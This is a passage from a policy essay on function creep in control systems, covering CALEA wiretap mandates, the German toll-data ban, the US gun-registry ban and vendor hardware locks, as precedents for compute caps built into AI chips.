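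The FCC interpreted "substantial portion" as referring to the functions that a service replaced for one subscriber, however few people had switched. But in 1994 the committee had said the clause covered a service that replaced local telephone service for a substantial portion of the public in a state. Few households used internet telephony in 2005, so it might have failed the committee's test.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that nobody had shown a need. Courts had issued only eight orders for internet wiretaps in 2005, down from 12 in each of the two previous years. These figures may understate the need, because they leave out foreign intelligence taps and police may not seek orders they can't carry out.

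For this extension, the government reused the law rather than existing equipment, which is what BT reused with Cleanfeed. Broadband providers needed their own systems because a tap built into a telephone exchange is no help to a cable company. Congress had authorised at least $500 million in 1994 to adapt equipment already in place, but EFF complained that the 2005 mandate was unfunded. An extension can therefore cost the government that orders it little, even when the total cost is high.

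### The 2006 appeal

Universities, libraries, technology companies and civil liberties groups challenged the ruling. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Under the Chevron doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they thought another reading was better. The majority considered the FCC's reading reasonable because CALEA was a law enforcement statute with its own wording and purpose.

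Judge Harry Edwards dissented on extending CALEA to broadband. CALEA excludes information services, which it defines as ones that reach customers "via telecommunications". Edwards argued that if the FCC could split off the telecommunications part and regulate it, the exclusion would protect nothing. He called the FCC's interpretation "utter gobbledygook". He accepted that the extension might help the police, but said that only Congress could grant it. He had no such objection to covering internet telephony, which does the same job as a telephone.

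Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, agreed with the dissent. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* quotes him as saying the decision stretched a law written for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006".

Internet telephony passes the test for closing a loophole, since a suspect could otherwise avoid a tap by changing phone company. The case for broadband is less clear. The FCC could fairly say that police had been able to tap dial-up traffic on ordinary phone lines, and that the 1994 report treated sending e-mail as covered and only storing it as excluded. But the same report listed internet service providers among the companies that did not have to build in access. Edwards had the better reading of the text, though the extension did serve the purpose the FBI's director had described. The extension was also made in public, with thousands of pages of comments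 and a court case, so it was not function creep in Koops's sense.

The Supreme Court abandoned the Chevron doctrine in 2024. This left the 2006 decision in place, but an agency that tried something similar today would have to persuade judges that its reading of the law was the best one.

The challengers also feared that the FCC would later extend CALEA throughout private networks, such as those on university campuses. The court refused to consider this, saying that they could sue if it happened. Courts normally treat predictions this way, so anyone who opposes a control because it might later be extended has to persuade the legislature or the agency. The equipment may already be in place by the time a court will hear the complaint.

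### A longer list of crimes

Title III, not CALEA, lists the crimes that justify a wiretap. Each time Congress adds a crime to the list, the police can use the existing access points for a new purpose without any change to the equipment.

The 1968 list included espionage, treason, murder, kidnapping, robbery, extortion, bribery, counterfeiting and drug dealing. Congress has since added many others, including the sexual exploitation of children, passport fraud, computer fraud, terrorism offences, price-fixing and the theft of medical products. The list has grown from roughly two dozen offences to more than a hundred, although the totals depend on how one counts statutes that cover several crimes. In 1986 Congress went further for e-mail and other electronic messages, allowing federal prosecutors to ask to intercept them when investigating any federal felony.

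The official figures show much less growth in actual use. The 2015 and 2025 figures below come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Drug Policy Facts' *Total Number of Wiretaps for Drug Offenses in the US* quotes the official report for 2019, and the total for that year is calculated from the percentage.

| Year | Authorised wiretaps | Drugs as the most serious offence | Share |
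|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 3,292 | 79% |
| 2019 | about 3,200 | 1,266 | 39% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 887 | 51% |

The share of wiretaps for drug cases fell between 2015 and 2025 because the number of drug wiretaps fell. The number in which drugs were not the most serious offence barely changed, from 856 in 2015 to 848 in 2025, so the falling share does not show that the police are using wiretaps for more kinds of crime. The low drug share in 2019 may partly reflect how officials classified cases, since the category for "other" offences also contains some related to drugs. Drug and "other" offences together made up 76% of applications in 2019 and 83% in 2025.

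Drugs, conspiracy and murder were all on the 1968 list, and they still account for most wiretaps. The crimes that Congress added later have therefore expanded police powers far more than they have changed how the police usually use wiretaps. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rarely used power can still matter a great deal to the people it is used against. The fall in the total number of wiretaps doesn't prove restraint, because the police may have turned to stored messages and location records, which they can get without a wiretap order.

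### Intruders in Greece and the United States

American wiretaps had many lawful users from the start, because CALEA's definition of government includes states and cities with wiretap powers. In 2025, 48 jurisdictions had laws allowing such surveillance, and 25 of them reported using it. Intruders are a different problem because they gain access without a legislature's approval.

From 2004 until March 2005, unknown people listened to more than a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network. Their targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and the mayor of Athens. They misused interception functions that the manufacturer had built into the network's equipment for lawful taps. The Greek government disclosed the affair in February 2006, and the country's communications privacy authority later fined Vodafone €76 million.

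The American intrusions were much larger. In 2024 officials disclosed that a hacking group called Salt Typhoon, which they linked to the Chinese government, had entered the networks of American phone and internet companies. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the hackers entered nine or more major providers, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump. Jacobs, in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*, gives a total of more than 200 providers.

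In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. Such information can reveal to a foreign government which of its agents the police suspect. But the statement does not establish that the hackers entered the networks through the wiretap systems. The hackers also stole customers' call records, which carriers would have kept even if Congress had never passed CALEA, so only part of the damage can be blamed on built-in access.

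### Is a takeover function creep?

These break-ins were abuse, not function creep, but both risks arise because the access point exists even when nobody has a lawful reason to use it. Anyone deciding whether to build one should consider both. Allowing wiretaps for fewer crimes would not have stopped Salt Typhoon, and the FCC could still have extended the wiretap requirements in 2005 if the systems had been perfectly secure. For AI chips, an intruder would most want the key that signs firmware updates or licences, because it could let the holder shut down other people's chips.

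In 2015 the journalist James Bamford, relying partly on former American intelligence officials, reported that Greece had allowed the US National Security Agency to tap phones for the security of the 2004 Olympics, and that the agency kept listening after the Games. Neither government has confirmed this. If the report is true, the agency used access granted for one purpose for another, which makes the Greek case much closer to function creep than a break-in would be.

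### Who has to secure the access point

In January 2025 the FCC tried to use CALEA against intruders by ruling that the section requiring carriers to control who activates a tap also obliged them to secure their networks. Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025) reports that the new chairman, Brendan Carr, thought the ruling exceeded the agency's authority. According to Jacobs, Carr also argued that the ruling had turned a law about lawful interception into a general cybersecurity statute. The FCC revoked it in November 2025 by two votes to one. The episode shows that an extension of CALEA can be reversed within a year.

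The FCC chose to rely on voluntary measures, which outsiders have found hard to check. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had refused to hand over reviews of their security (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry*). A House investigation then found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, which does not by itself show that the firm took part. In September senators from both parties proposed security standards with independent certification, but these would also be voluntary (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

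Gallagher reports that CISA commissioned a study in 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, then withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to prevent the intrusions. That is possible but unproven, since Congress would still have had to pass a law and carriers would have had to comply in time.

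### Where CALEA stopped

More than thirty years after Congress passed it, CALEA still leaves out much of modern communication. It does not cover web hosting, stored e-mail, private networks, messaging apps, or internet calls on services that don't connect to the ordinary phone system. The FCC opened a second proceeding in October 2005 on extending the law to more internet telephone services, but those calls are still not covered. A café that buys broadband for its customers does not become a carrier under the law. Carriers do not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and hold the information needed to undo it.

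These gaps hinder the police and give officials a strong motive to widen the law. In 2025, police encountered encryption in 525 reported wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them, or 93%, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. In 2010, the Obama administration began preparing legislation that would have made internet messaging and calling services build in wiretap access, but it never sent Congress a bill. In 2016, during the FBI's dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to provide readable data when a court ordered it, but they never formally introduced it. Three Republican senators introduced a similar bill in 2020, which never received a vote.

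Technology companies and security researchers opposed these proposals, arguing that access built for the police would also attract intruders. The form of the law probably mattered too. In 2005 the FCC could act alone because CALEA let it add services that replaced the telephone. Extending CALEA to encrypted messaging would have required a new statute, which supporters could not get passed. A law that put a training cap into chips could also let an agency add whatever replaced large training runs. The cap could then keep up with new techniques, but the agency could also extend it without another vote.

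## Control systems that kept to their purpose

CALEA still doesn't require messaging apps to build in wiretap access, but its critics remember it for its extension to broadband. A control that keeps the same purpose for twenty years rarely comes up in arguments about whether controls spread, because it attracts hardly any of the lawsuits, news stories and academic papers that follow when a control does spread.

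### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Selection bias arises when the chance of hearing about a case depends on how it turned out. Suppose governments and companies build 100 control systems, and 20 of them spread beyond their purpose. If writers notice 80% of the systems that spread and 5% of those that don't, they will know of 16 that spread and 4 that didn't. Anyone who counts the known cases will conclude that 80% of controls spread. The base rate, meaning the share among all the systems built, is only 20%. In terms of odds,

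odds among known cases = true odds × (chance of noticing a system that spread ÷ chance of noticing one that didn't)

Here the true odds are 1 to 4 and the ratio in brackets is 16, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a list of notorious cases can't be corrected by calculation.

Such a list would probably leave out banknote detection. Central banks developed software that recognises banknotes, and since about 2004 Adobe Photoshop has refused to process detailed images of them. Many colour copiers refuse to copy them too. Publishers might have liked copiers to recognise their books as well, but no such extension has come to light in two decades. (The detection code is secret, so an extension might be hard to spot.)

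Finding the base rate of function creep would require a kind of study that does not seem to exist. Researchers would have to choose cases without regard to how they turned out, for instance by listing every control that the law in five countries required between 1990 and 2005. They would take each system's purpose from documents of the time, follow the system for a fixed period, and record any new targets, data, users or sanctions. They would also count years in operation, because a control that ran for two years had less chance to spread than one that ran for thirty. And they would need comparable cases where nobody built the control, to see how often the same restriction was introduced anyway.

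Picking out examples of restraint can't supply a rate either. It can show that spread is not inevitable, and suggest what prevented it.

### Germany's lorry toll

Since January 2005, Germany has charged heavy lorries for the distance they drive on its motorways. The operator, Toll Collect, records each lorry's number plate, its route, and the place and time of payment. Inspectors can add a photograph of the vehicle and the driver's name. These records would clearly be useful to the police.

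The original bill before the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, allowed this data to be used only for collecting the toll and checking that drivers had paid. A court weakened that rule before the toll started. In August 2003, after thieves took a container lorry fitted with a Toll Collect device, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of its data, reasoning that the code of criminal procedure limited the restriction. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, reports that parliament responded in 2004 by adding a sentence that prohibits anyone from transmitting, using or seizing the data under any other law. The federal data protection commissioner had suggested the addition, which meant that a general police power could no longer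 override the restriction.

The next dispute came in 2005, when a driver killed someone with his lorry and the law barred prosecutors from using the toll data. The interior minister said his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the ban. The Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the ban applied. The group opposed access even in a murder inquiry. Its *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden* argues that the police in one such case knew only that the killer might be a lorry driver, so they would be searching the records of hundreds or thousands of uninvolved people.

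Parliament's researchers concluded that the 2005 case gave no good reason to doubt that the ban was constitutional, because nothing showed that toll data was the only way to solve the crime. But they also suggested considering whether to align the toll law with general data protection law, which allowed disclosure for prosecuting crimes, so the proposal to open the records did not come only from the police.

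Police access to toll data became an issue again in 2013. Over several years, a man had shot at vehicles on German motorways hundreds of times. The law barred the federal criminal police from searching the toll records, so they set up their own number-plate readers on several stretches of motorway and compared the plates with the times and places of the attacks. They caught him that June. In the autumn, the interior minister again proposed opening the toll data for serious crimes, and again failed. The ban held. The police had obtained similar data another way, but this took more work and covered fewer roads, which is roughly what a useful barrier should achieve.

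The ban still stands. Parliament carried it over into a new toll law in 2011. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2021), a government bill that let a federal agency calculate some tolls itself, applied the ban to the data the agency would receive. The latest amendment, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025) in December 2025, gives the system new data but leaves the ban unchanged. It allows tolling through a phone app that reports to the operator every five to ten minutes. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), inspectors may collect app data going back ten hours and keep collecting it for up to 90 minutes after a check.

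The toll has also expanded to lighter vehicles, though the system still serves to collect tolls. It first applied to lorries of 12 tonnes or more, and since July 2024 it has covered vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2025) records that one party asked whether the app would lead to tolls on vehicles from 2.5 tonnes, since earlier objections to charging them had been technical.

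The permitted uses of the data have widened slightly. The 2021 bill replaced "business statistics" with the broader "statistical purposes". A later bill before the Deutscher Bundestag proposed allowing pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the identity, for other purposes such as monitoring how full lorry parks are. Such uses had previously required anonymised data, which nobody can trace back to a vehicle. Toll Collect's *Data protection* says the operator uses all data only for billing, which is not quite true if statistics count as a use. These steps are small and mostly harmless, but a series of them could change the system's purpose without anyone reopening the question of police access.

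### The American ban on a gun registry

American gun dealers must record who buys each gun, and the federal government may not turn those records into a registry of owners. In 1978 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms proposed that dealers report their sales every quarter. Congress responded by refusing to fund any effort to centralise dealers' records. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 then prohibited new regulations that would set up a registry or move dealers' records to a government facility.

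The police can still trace a gun found at a crime scene. They send its description and serial number to ATF's tracing centre in West Virginia. Staff there ask the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the gun, ask the wholesaler which dealer it sold the gun to, and ask the dealer for the buyer's name. When a dealer closes, its records go to the centre, which held more than 900 million of them by late 2021, most as digital images. Congress does not let ATF search them by name, so staff find the right dealer and page through the images.

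This case is a harder test of the barrier premise than the toll. Ordinary text-recognition software could make the images searchable, so ATF could build much of a registry cheaply, and some officials and campaigners would welcome one. ATF lacks this search capacity because of the law. Its absence helps because building a registry would require a deliberate technical project, which auditors can look for.

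They have found some breaches. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on four ATF data systems and found that two had not always complied with the funding ban. In one of the two, ATF had gathered closed dealers' electronic records on a single server, which it wiped during the audit. The office also found that ATF had kept the names of more than 10,000 buyers longer than its own policy allowed. ATF corrected these breaches, none of which amounted to a national registry.

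The ban has lasted partly because gun owners are numerous and well organised, and because the National Rifle Association watches ATF closely. The ban also slows traces, which can delay a murder investigation. It does not bind the states, some of which keep their own records of gun sales.

### Controls that opponents stopped early

Germany also passed a website-blocking law that it never applied. In June 2009 parliament voted to have the federal criminal police compile a secret list of child abuse sites that internet providers would have to block. More than 130,000 people signed a petition against it. To address fears of function creep, the law barred the use of the blocking equipment to enforce civil claims such as copyright. After an election that September, a party that had opposed the law joined the government, and the new government told the police to ask hosting companies to delete the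 material instead. Parliament repealed the law in 2011.

Copyright blocking came to Germany anyway. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice accepted in principle that copyright owners could require internet providers to block a site if the owners had first tried to act against its operator and host. In 2021 the largest providers began blocking pirate sites under an agreement with the copyright industry. Germany offers rare evidence of what happens without a child protection filter. It never switched one on and got copyright blocks about ten years after Britain did, so Cleanfeed may have sped up copyright blocking in Britain more than it caused it.

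Apple dropped its phone scanner before any customer used it. In August 2021 more than 90 civil society groups asked the company to abandon the plan, and Apple postponed it a few weeks later. Apple had insisted that year that its design would prevent expansion. But in an August 2023 letter to a child protection group, it gave its critics' argument as its reason for cancelling, warning that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to scan for others. Cancelling also drew a lawsuit in December 2024 from a woman whose childhood abuse had been photographed, who said Apple had failed to detect such images in iCloud.

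The Clipper chip got slightly further. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while allowing the police to listen with a court order. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies held half of the key each. The chip also sent a small block of data with every call so investigators could tell which key they needed.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users of the Clipper chip could keep its encryption while preventing government access. Each transmission included a block of data that let the government recover the key. The receiving chip checked this block only against a 16-bit checksum, so a forged one would pass after about 65,000 random tries. That took about 40 minutes on the equipment he tested, which was too slow for a phone call but practical for e-mail. Privacy groups campaigned against the chip, and foreign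 customers had little reason to buy a product to which the US government held the keys. Few phones with the chip sold except to the government, which had given up on it by 1996.

Use of the Clipper chip was officially voluntary. But government documents that a privacy group obtained in 1995 show that officials had concluded the scheme would work only if the law required it in all encryption products. The motive premise was therefore true of Clipper before the chip had any real users.

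No control came into wide use in any of these three cases, so they don't test whether a barrier can prevent one from being redirected. They do show that opponents can win early, when Volokh's mechanisms have had the least time to work.

### The wartime census

A strong legal rule can also fail to keep data to its original purpose. In 1940, the law allowed only sworn Census Bureau employees to see individual census answers, and President Roosevelt had publicly assured people that nobody would be harmed by responding. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the bureau gave the army tables showing how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each small area, down to city blocks in some places. The army used them to help remove about 120,000 people from the West Coast. The tables contained no names, so sharing them arguably complied with the confidentiality rule, but the people who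 answered the census would never have accepted this use of their data.

In March 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality rule through the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Department give individual census answers to other agencies for use in the war. In 2007 the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published records showing that the Census Bureau had used this power in August 1943, when it took a week to give the Secret Service information on 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The power lapsed in 1947, and the confidentiality rule has applied again since then.

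### Which conditions recur

| System | Time in operation | What held it back, or failed to |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry toll data | Since 2005 | A ban that names seizure, a data protection commissioner and civil liberties groups |
| Gun dealers' records | Registry ban since 1986 | A ban in statute, no search by name, a powerful lobby |
| German blocking law | Never applied | Public opposition and a change of government |
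| Apple's scanner | Never deployed | Public opposition and Apple's fear of further demands |
| Clipper chip | Briefly, on few phones | A technical flaw, organised opposition and a lack of buyers |
| 1940 census answers | Rule suspended 1942–47 | A ban in statute, which Congress lifted |

Only the toll and gun records have kept to their purpose through decades of use, and both were protected by a specific ban in statute. The census had such a ban too, but it did not protect Japanese Americans in 1942. The outcomes probably differed because of who stood to lose. Hauliers, motorists and gun owners have lobbyists and votes. Japanese Americans were a small minority whom much of the public regarded as enemies, and immigrants from Japan could not become citizens. War also gave the government a reason to act quickly that a murder inquiry does not.

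Both systems would have been easy to redirect, since the toll records already existed and software could search the gun records. Difficulty therefore does little to explain why they kept to their purpose. There was also a motive to extend at least the toll system, because ministers asked for its data more than once. The barriers held anyway, which refutes any claim that an easy and tempting extension is bound to happen.

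These cases are much weaker evidence of how often barriers fail. At the 5% yearly risk assumed earlier, a system would have a 34% chance of lasting 21 years without spreading to new uses, and at 1% it would have an 81% chance. The toll's record of not spreading to police use is consistent with either risk. Its kind of protection also wouldn't transfer fully to AI chips. American chip makers could lobby against a wider rule much as gun owners do, but many of the customers it might shut out would be foreign companies, with no vote in the country that made the rule.

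## Vendor software locks on hardware that customers own

Germany's toll operator had little to gain from opening its records to the police, but a company that controls the software in hardware it has sold may make money by imposing new restrictions on its customers. Makers of printers, tractors and processors have all imposed such restrictions, several of which apply to chips used for AI.

### How a vendor limits a device after selling it

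These locks rely heavily on signed firmware, which leaves the owner no easy way to install a version without the restriction. The vendor can also put checks in the driver, the program through which a computer controls a graphics card or other hardware. A card needs its vendor's driver to reach full speed, so the vendor can use the driver to monitor what the card is doing and slow it down. A feature key is a signed code that switches on a part of the chip that the customer already has but could not use.

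Licence terms can restrict how customers use their hardware without any technical lock. The customer owns the chip but has only conditional permission to use the driver, a distinction NVIDIA makes explicitly in the licence for its GeForce gaming cards. A customer who breaks a condition loses that permission automatically, and NVIDIA may suspend it for anyone who sues the company.

### Section 1201, printers and tractors

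In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools to do so. Congress was mainly worried about pirated films, music and software. But the program inside a printer or tractor is also a copyrighted work, so an owner who gets past the lock around it may break the law without copying anything. A first offence committed wilfully and for commercial gain can bring up to five years in prison.

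The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one has covered tractor repairs since 2015. But the exemptions do not allow anyone to sell unlocking tools, so they are of little use to farmers who can't write their own.

The printer company Lexmark sold cheaper toner cartridges to customers who agreed to use them once and return them. A chip on each cartridge exchanged a code with the printer so that refilled cartridges would not work. When Static Control Components made a substitute chip, Lexmark sued it under section 1201. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled against Lexmark because anyone who bought the printer could already read its program from memory, so the chip controlled use of the printer, not access to the copyrighted code. In a separate case in 2017, the Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents to control a cartridge after selling it.

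Neither ruling stops a vendor from building a lock. The reasoning in the first may not apply to a company that encrypts its firmware. The second applies to goods that a company sells, but NVIDIA licenses its drivers rather than selling them.

Competition law offers another remedy. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, with Illinois and Minnesota, sued the tractor maker John Deere. They allege that Deere supplies its full repair software only to authorised dealers, so farmers have to pay dealers for repairs that the farmers or independent mechanics could do. Deere denies breaking the law. Three more states joined the case, and in June 2025 a federal judge rejected Deere's attempt to end the case on the written pleadings. The case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025.

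### NVIDIA's mining limiter

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which meant making their computers repeat a particular calculation. Gaming cards were good at this, and when Ethereum's price soared, miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA responded with a limiter on the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the driver would detect attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and roughly halve the card's mining speed, or hash rate. NVIDIA launched a line of dedicated mining cards at the same time.

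Ethereum mining is easy to recognise because it spends nearly all its time fetching data from random places in the card's memory, unlike games and even most other heavy computing (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). Smith had not seen Nvidia's limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. The limiter also did not slow mining of cryptocurrencies that use different algorithms, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*.

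Notebookcheck reported an NVIDIA employee's claim that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware would prevent anyone from removing the RTX 3060's mining limiter. Within three weeks of the launch, NVIDIA accidentally removed much of the limiter itself by releasing a developer driver that did not include all of the limiter's code. The cards accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. In *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021), Smith points out that the driver had no expiry date and that NVIDIA could not stop people from sharing copies.

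Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that a later driver restored the limiter. Owners of the first cards could still keep using the faulty driver. NVIDIA closed this gap on cards it began shipping in May, whose firmware rejected drivers older than a set version. CNAS would apply the same principle to AI chips by preventing them from running on outdated firmware.

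Before the launch, NVIDIA had said that it was focused on the RTX 3060 "currently" and was not slowing cards it had already sold. By the end of May it was adding the limiter to newly made cards of three other models, which it labelled, while leaving older cards unchanged. It did not limit the RTX 3090, which was expensive and less popular with miners. This extension was quick, but it was not function creep, because the limiter still served to keep miners from buying cards that gamers could have used.

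NVIDIA probably had motives besides helping gamers. Smith notes that the mining cards sold for higher prices, and that if miners bought fewer gaming cards, fewer would reach the second-hand market when the boom ended. A glut of used cards had hurt NVIDIA after the previous boom, in 2018.

Ethereum abandoned mining on 15 September 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that about a month later NVIDIA released a driver without the mining limiter and did not mention the change in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a journalist's test of one card on a cryptocurrency with nearly the same algorithm as Ethereum's, in which the card's speed rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second. Miners had already found ways around the limiter, such as mining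 a second currency at the same time to use the capacity it left idle.

The limiter on Ethereum mining is a precedent for hardware that detects a type of workload and slows it down. It worked without information about who owned the card or what the coins would pay for. Detecting AI training would be harder. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same public algorithm, because a miner who altered it would earn nothing, while AI developers can rearrange their calculations as they like. Training also uses largely the same kinds of operation as running a finished model. And the limiter responded only to what one card was doing at that moment, whereas a training cap would depend on the total computation across many chips over months.

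A vendor that only wanted to keep customers from training AI on cheap cards would not need that total. A crude detector that caught most training would be enough, even if it could never enforce a cap.

### Gaming cards in data centres

NVIDIA already had a reason to want such a detector. Around New Year 2018, it added a clause to the GeForce driver licence that prohibited use in data centres, except for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) compared a top gaming card at $699 with a data-centre card at more than $9,000. The data-centre card was much faster, but an engineer who supported medical researchers told the outlet that gaming cards were good enough for much of the researchers' work.

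NVIDIA said that it had never designed gaming cards to run around the clock in crowded racks. That may be true, but mining cards also run around the clock, and the licence clause allowed mining. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* suggests a commercial explanation. NVIDIA had long restricted the gaming cards' double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which matters in many scientific calculations but not in games. This kept many professional customers on the expensive products until newer kinds of work that needed less precision made the restriction less effective. The licence clause then gave NVIDIA a contractual way to keep such customers on those products.

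To enforce the clause, NVIDIA has to find out about a breach and act on it. A spokesperson told The Register that the company would talk to customers case by case and did not intend to stop research below data-centre scale. When asked to define a data centre, the spokesperson conceded that there were many types. The clause is still in the licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies might use built-in mechanisms to enforce their terms of service, and NVIDIA already has a term that such a mechanism could enforce.

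### CUDA programs on rival chips

Most people who write software for NVIDIA's chips use CUDA, the company's set of programming tools. A finished CUDA program contains instructions for NVIDIA hardware. To run it on a competitor's chip, the developer can recompile the original code with different tools. A user can also run it there without the developer's help, by using a translation layer that converts the finished program's instructions.

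NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) bars customers from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the output of its CUDA tools to translate it for a "non-NVIDIA platform". It also allows them to use the tools to develop applications only for systems with NVIDIA chips. The translation clause had been in the online licence since 2021, but many people noticed it only in 2024, after it appeared in the files that come with the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) names the translation project ZLUDA and several Chinese chip makers as the clause's likely targets, and notes that recompiling remains legal.

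European Union law limits the clause by overriding contracts that forbid decompiling a program when decompiling is indispensable for making independently written software work with it. NVIDIA can argue that it paid to develop CUDA and should not have to help competitors benefit from it, but much of what a translation layer converts is the customer's own program. An NVIDIA (2024) evaluation licence for its Maxine software went further and prohibited any use of the software to develop competing products.

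### Intel's paid features

Intel charged customers to use parts of server chips they had already bought. The chips in its On Demand scheme had built-in accelerators, which are circuits for jobs such as compressing data or searching a database in memory. Intel left some of them switched off until the customer paid, either once or according to use. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), written by an Intel engineer, describes how a feature is turned on. The owner first loads a certificate containing a key into the processor's permanent memory, then loads a signed token. The processor checks the token against the key before it turns the feature on.

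Ansari cites Intel's scheme as a parallel to the offline licence for AI chips, but the scheme seems to be over. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and no longer plans to support it, according to TechSpot. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 chips lack the feature. Customers' main complaint was that they seemed to be paying twice for the same circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. TechRadar reports that an earlier attempt to sell unlocking codes for a desktop processor also failed quickly.

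The technology apparently worked, and Intel had good reason to sell more features this way. Intel seems to have stopped because customers disliked the idea, though it has not given its reasons.

### AMD processors tied to one server maker

AMD's Platform Secure Boot protects servers against attackers who replace the firmware. An AMD server processor leaves the factory unlocked. The first time it starts in a server that uses the feature, the server permanently sets fuses in the processor to record which firmware signing key to trust. From then on, the processor works only on motherboards whose firmware is signed with that key.

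A processor from a Dell server will not run in a Lenovo one. ServeTheHome (2020) says it discovered this in 2018, when a processor its reviewers had tried in a Dell machine stopped working in their other systems. Nothing on the outside of a chip shows whether its fuses have been set to lock it to a vendor, which is a problem for anyone buying or selling used parts. In ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, Dell acknowledges the trade-off and says it preferred to err on the side of security. The outlet accepts that large customers were asking for the protection and that AMD was not trying to harm the second-hand market.

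But HPE, another large server maker, told ServeTheHome that it authenticates its firmware with a separate chip on its own motherboard and leaves the processor unlocked. The two methods may not be equally secure against every attack, but HPE's choice suggests that a server maker can check firmware without preventing the processor from working in other companies' servers.

### Segmentation, lock-in and exclusion

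These restrictions have different economic effects. Market segmentation means charging groups of customers different prices, usually by selling them different versions of a product. The mining limiter, the data-centre clause and Intel's paid features all did this. Lock-in makes it hard for existing customers to switch suppliers, as Lexmark's cartridges did, and as Deere's software does if the allegations are true. Exclusion keeps rivals from competing for customers at all. The ban on translating CUDA programs involves some lock-in and some exclusion, since it ties users to NVIDIA and denies other chip makers a large stock of software.

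Economists often defend segmentation, and an example shows why. Suppose a chip costs $300 to make, 100,000 gamers would pay up to $700 for it, and 10,000 data-centre buyers would pay up to $9,000. If the vendor has to charge everyone the same price, its profit is $44 million at $700 and $87 million at $9,000, so it chooses the higher price and gamers get no chips. If it can charge each group a different price, its profit is $127 million and gamers can buy the chip too. The extra profit can also help pay for designing the next chip.

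The defence of segmentation depends on how many buyers there are of each kind. With only 3,000 data-centre buyers, the vendor would make $41 million at $700 and $26 million at $9,000, so without segmentation everyone would pay $700. Segmentation would then raise the price for data centres without supplying any more customers. The argument also does not justify lock-in or exclusion, which need a separate defence, such as better security or a fair return on an investment.

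### What the vendors' record shows about motive

The motive premise is that someone able to redirect a control will want to. Hardware vendors have shown that they will restrict how customers use hardware the customers own when doing so is profitable, and NVIDIA extended its mining limiter to more models within three months. But NVIDIA, Intel and Lexmark designed their restrictions for commercial purposes from the start, rather than turning a public safety control into a sales tool. AMD's secure boot comes closest to that kind of change, but it included both security and lock-in from the first day.

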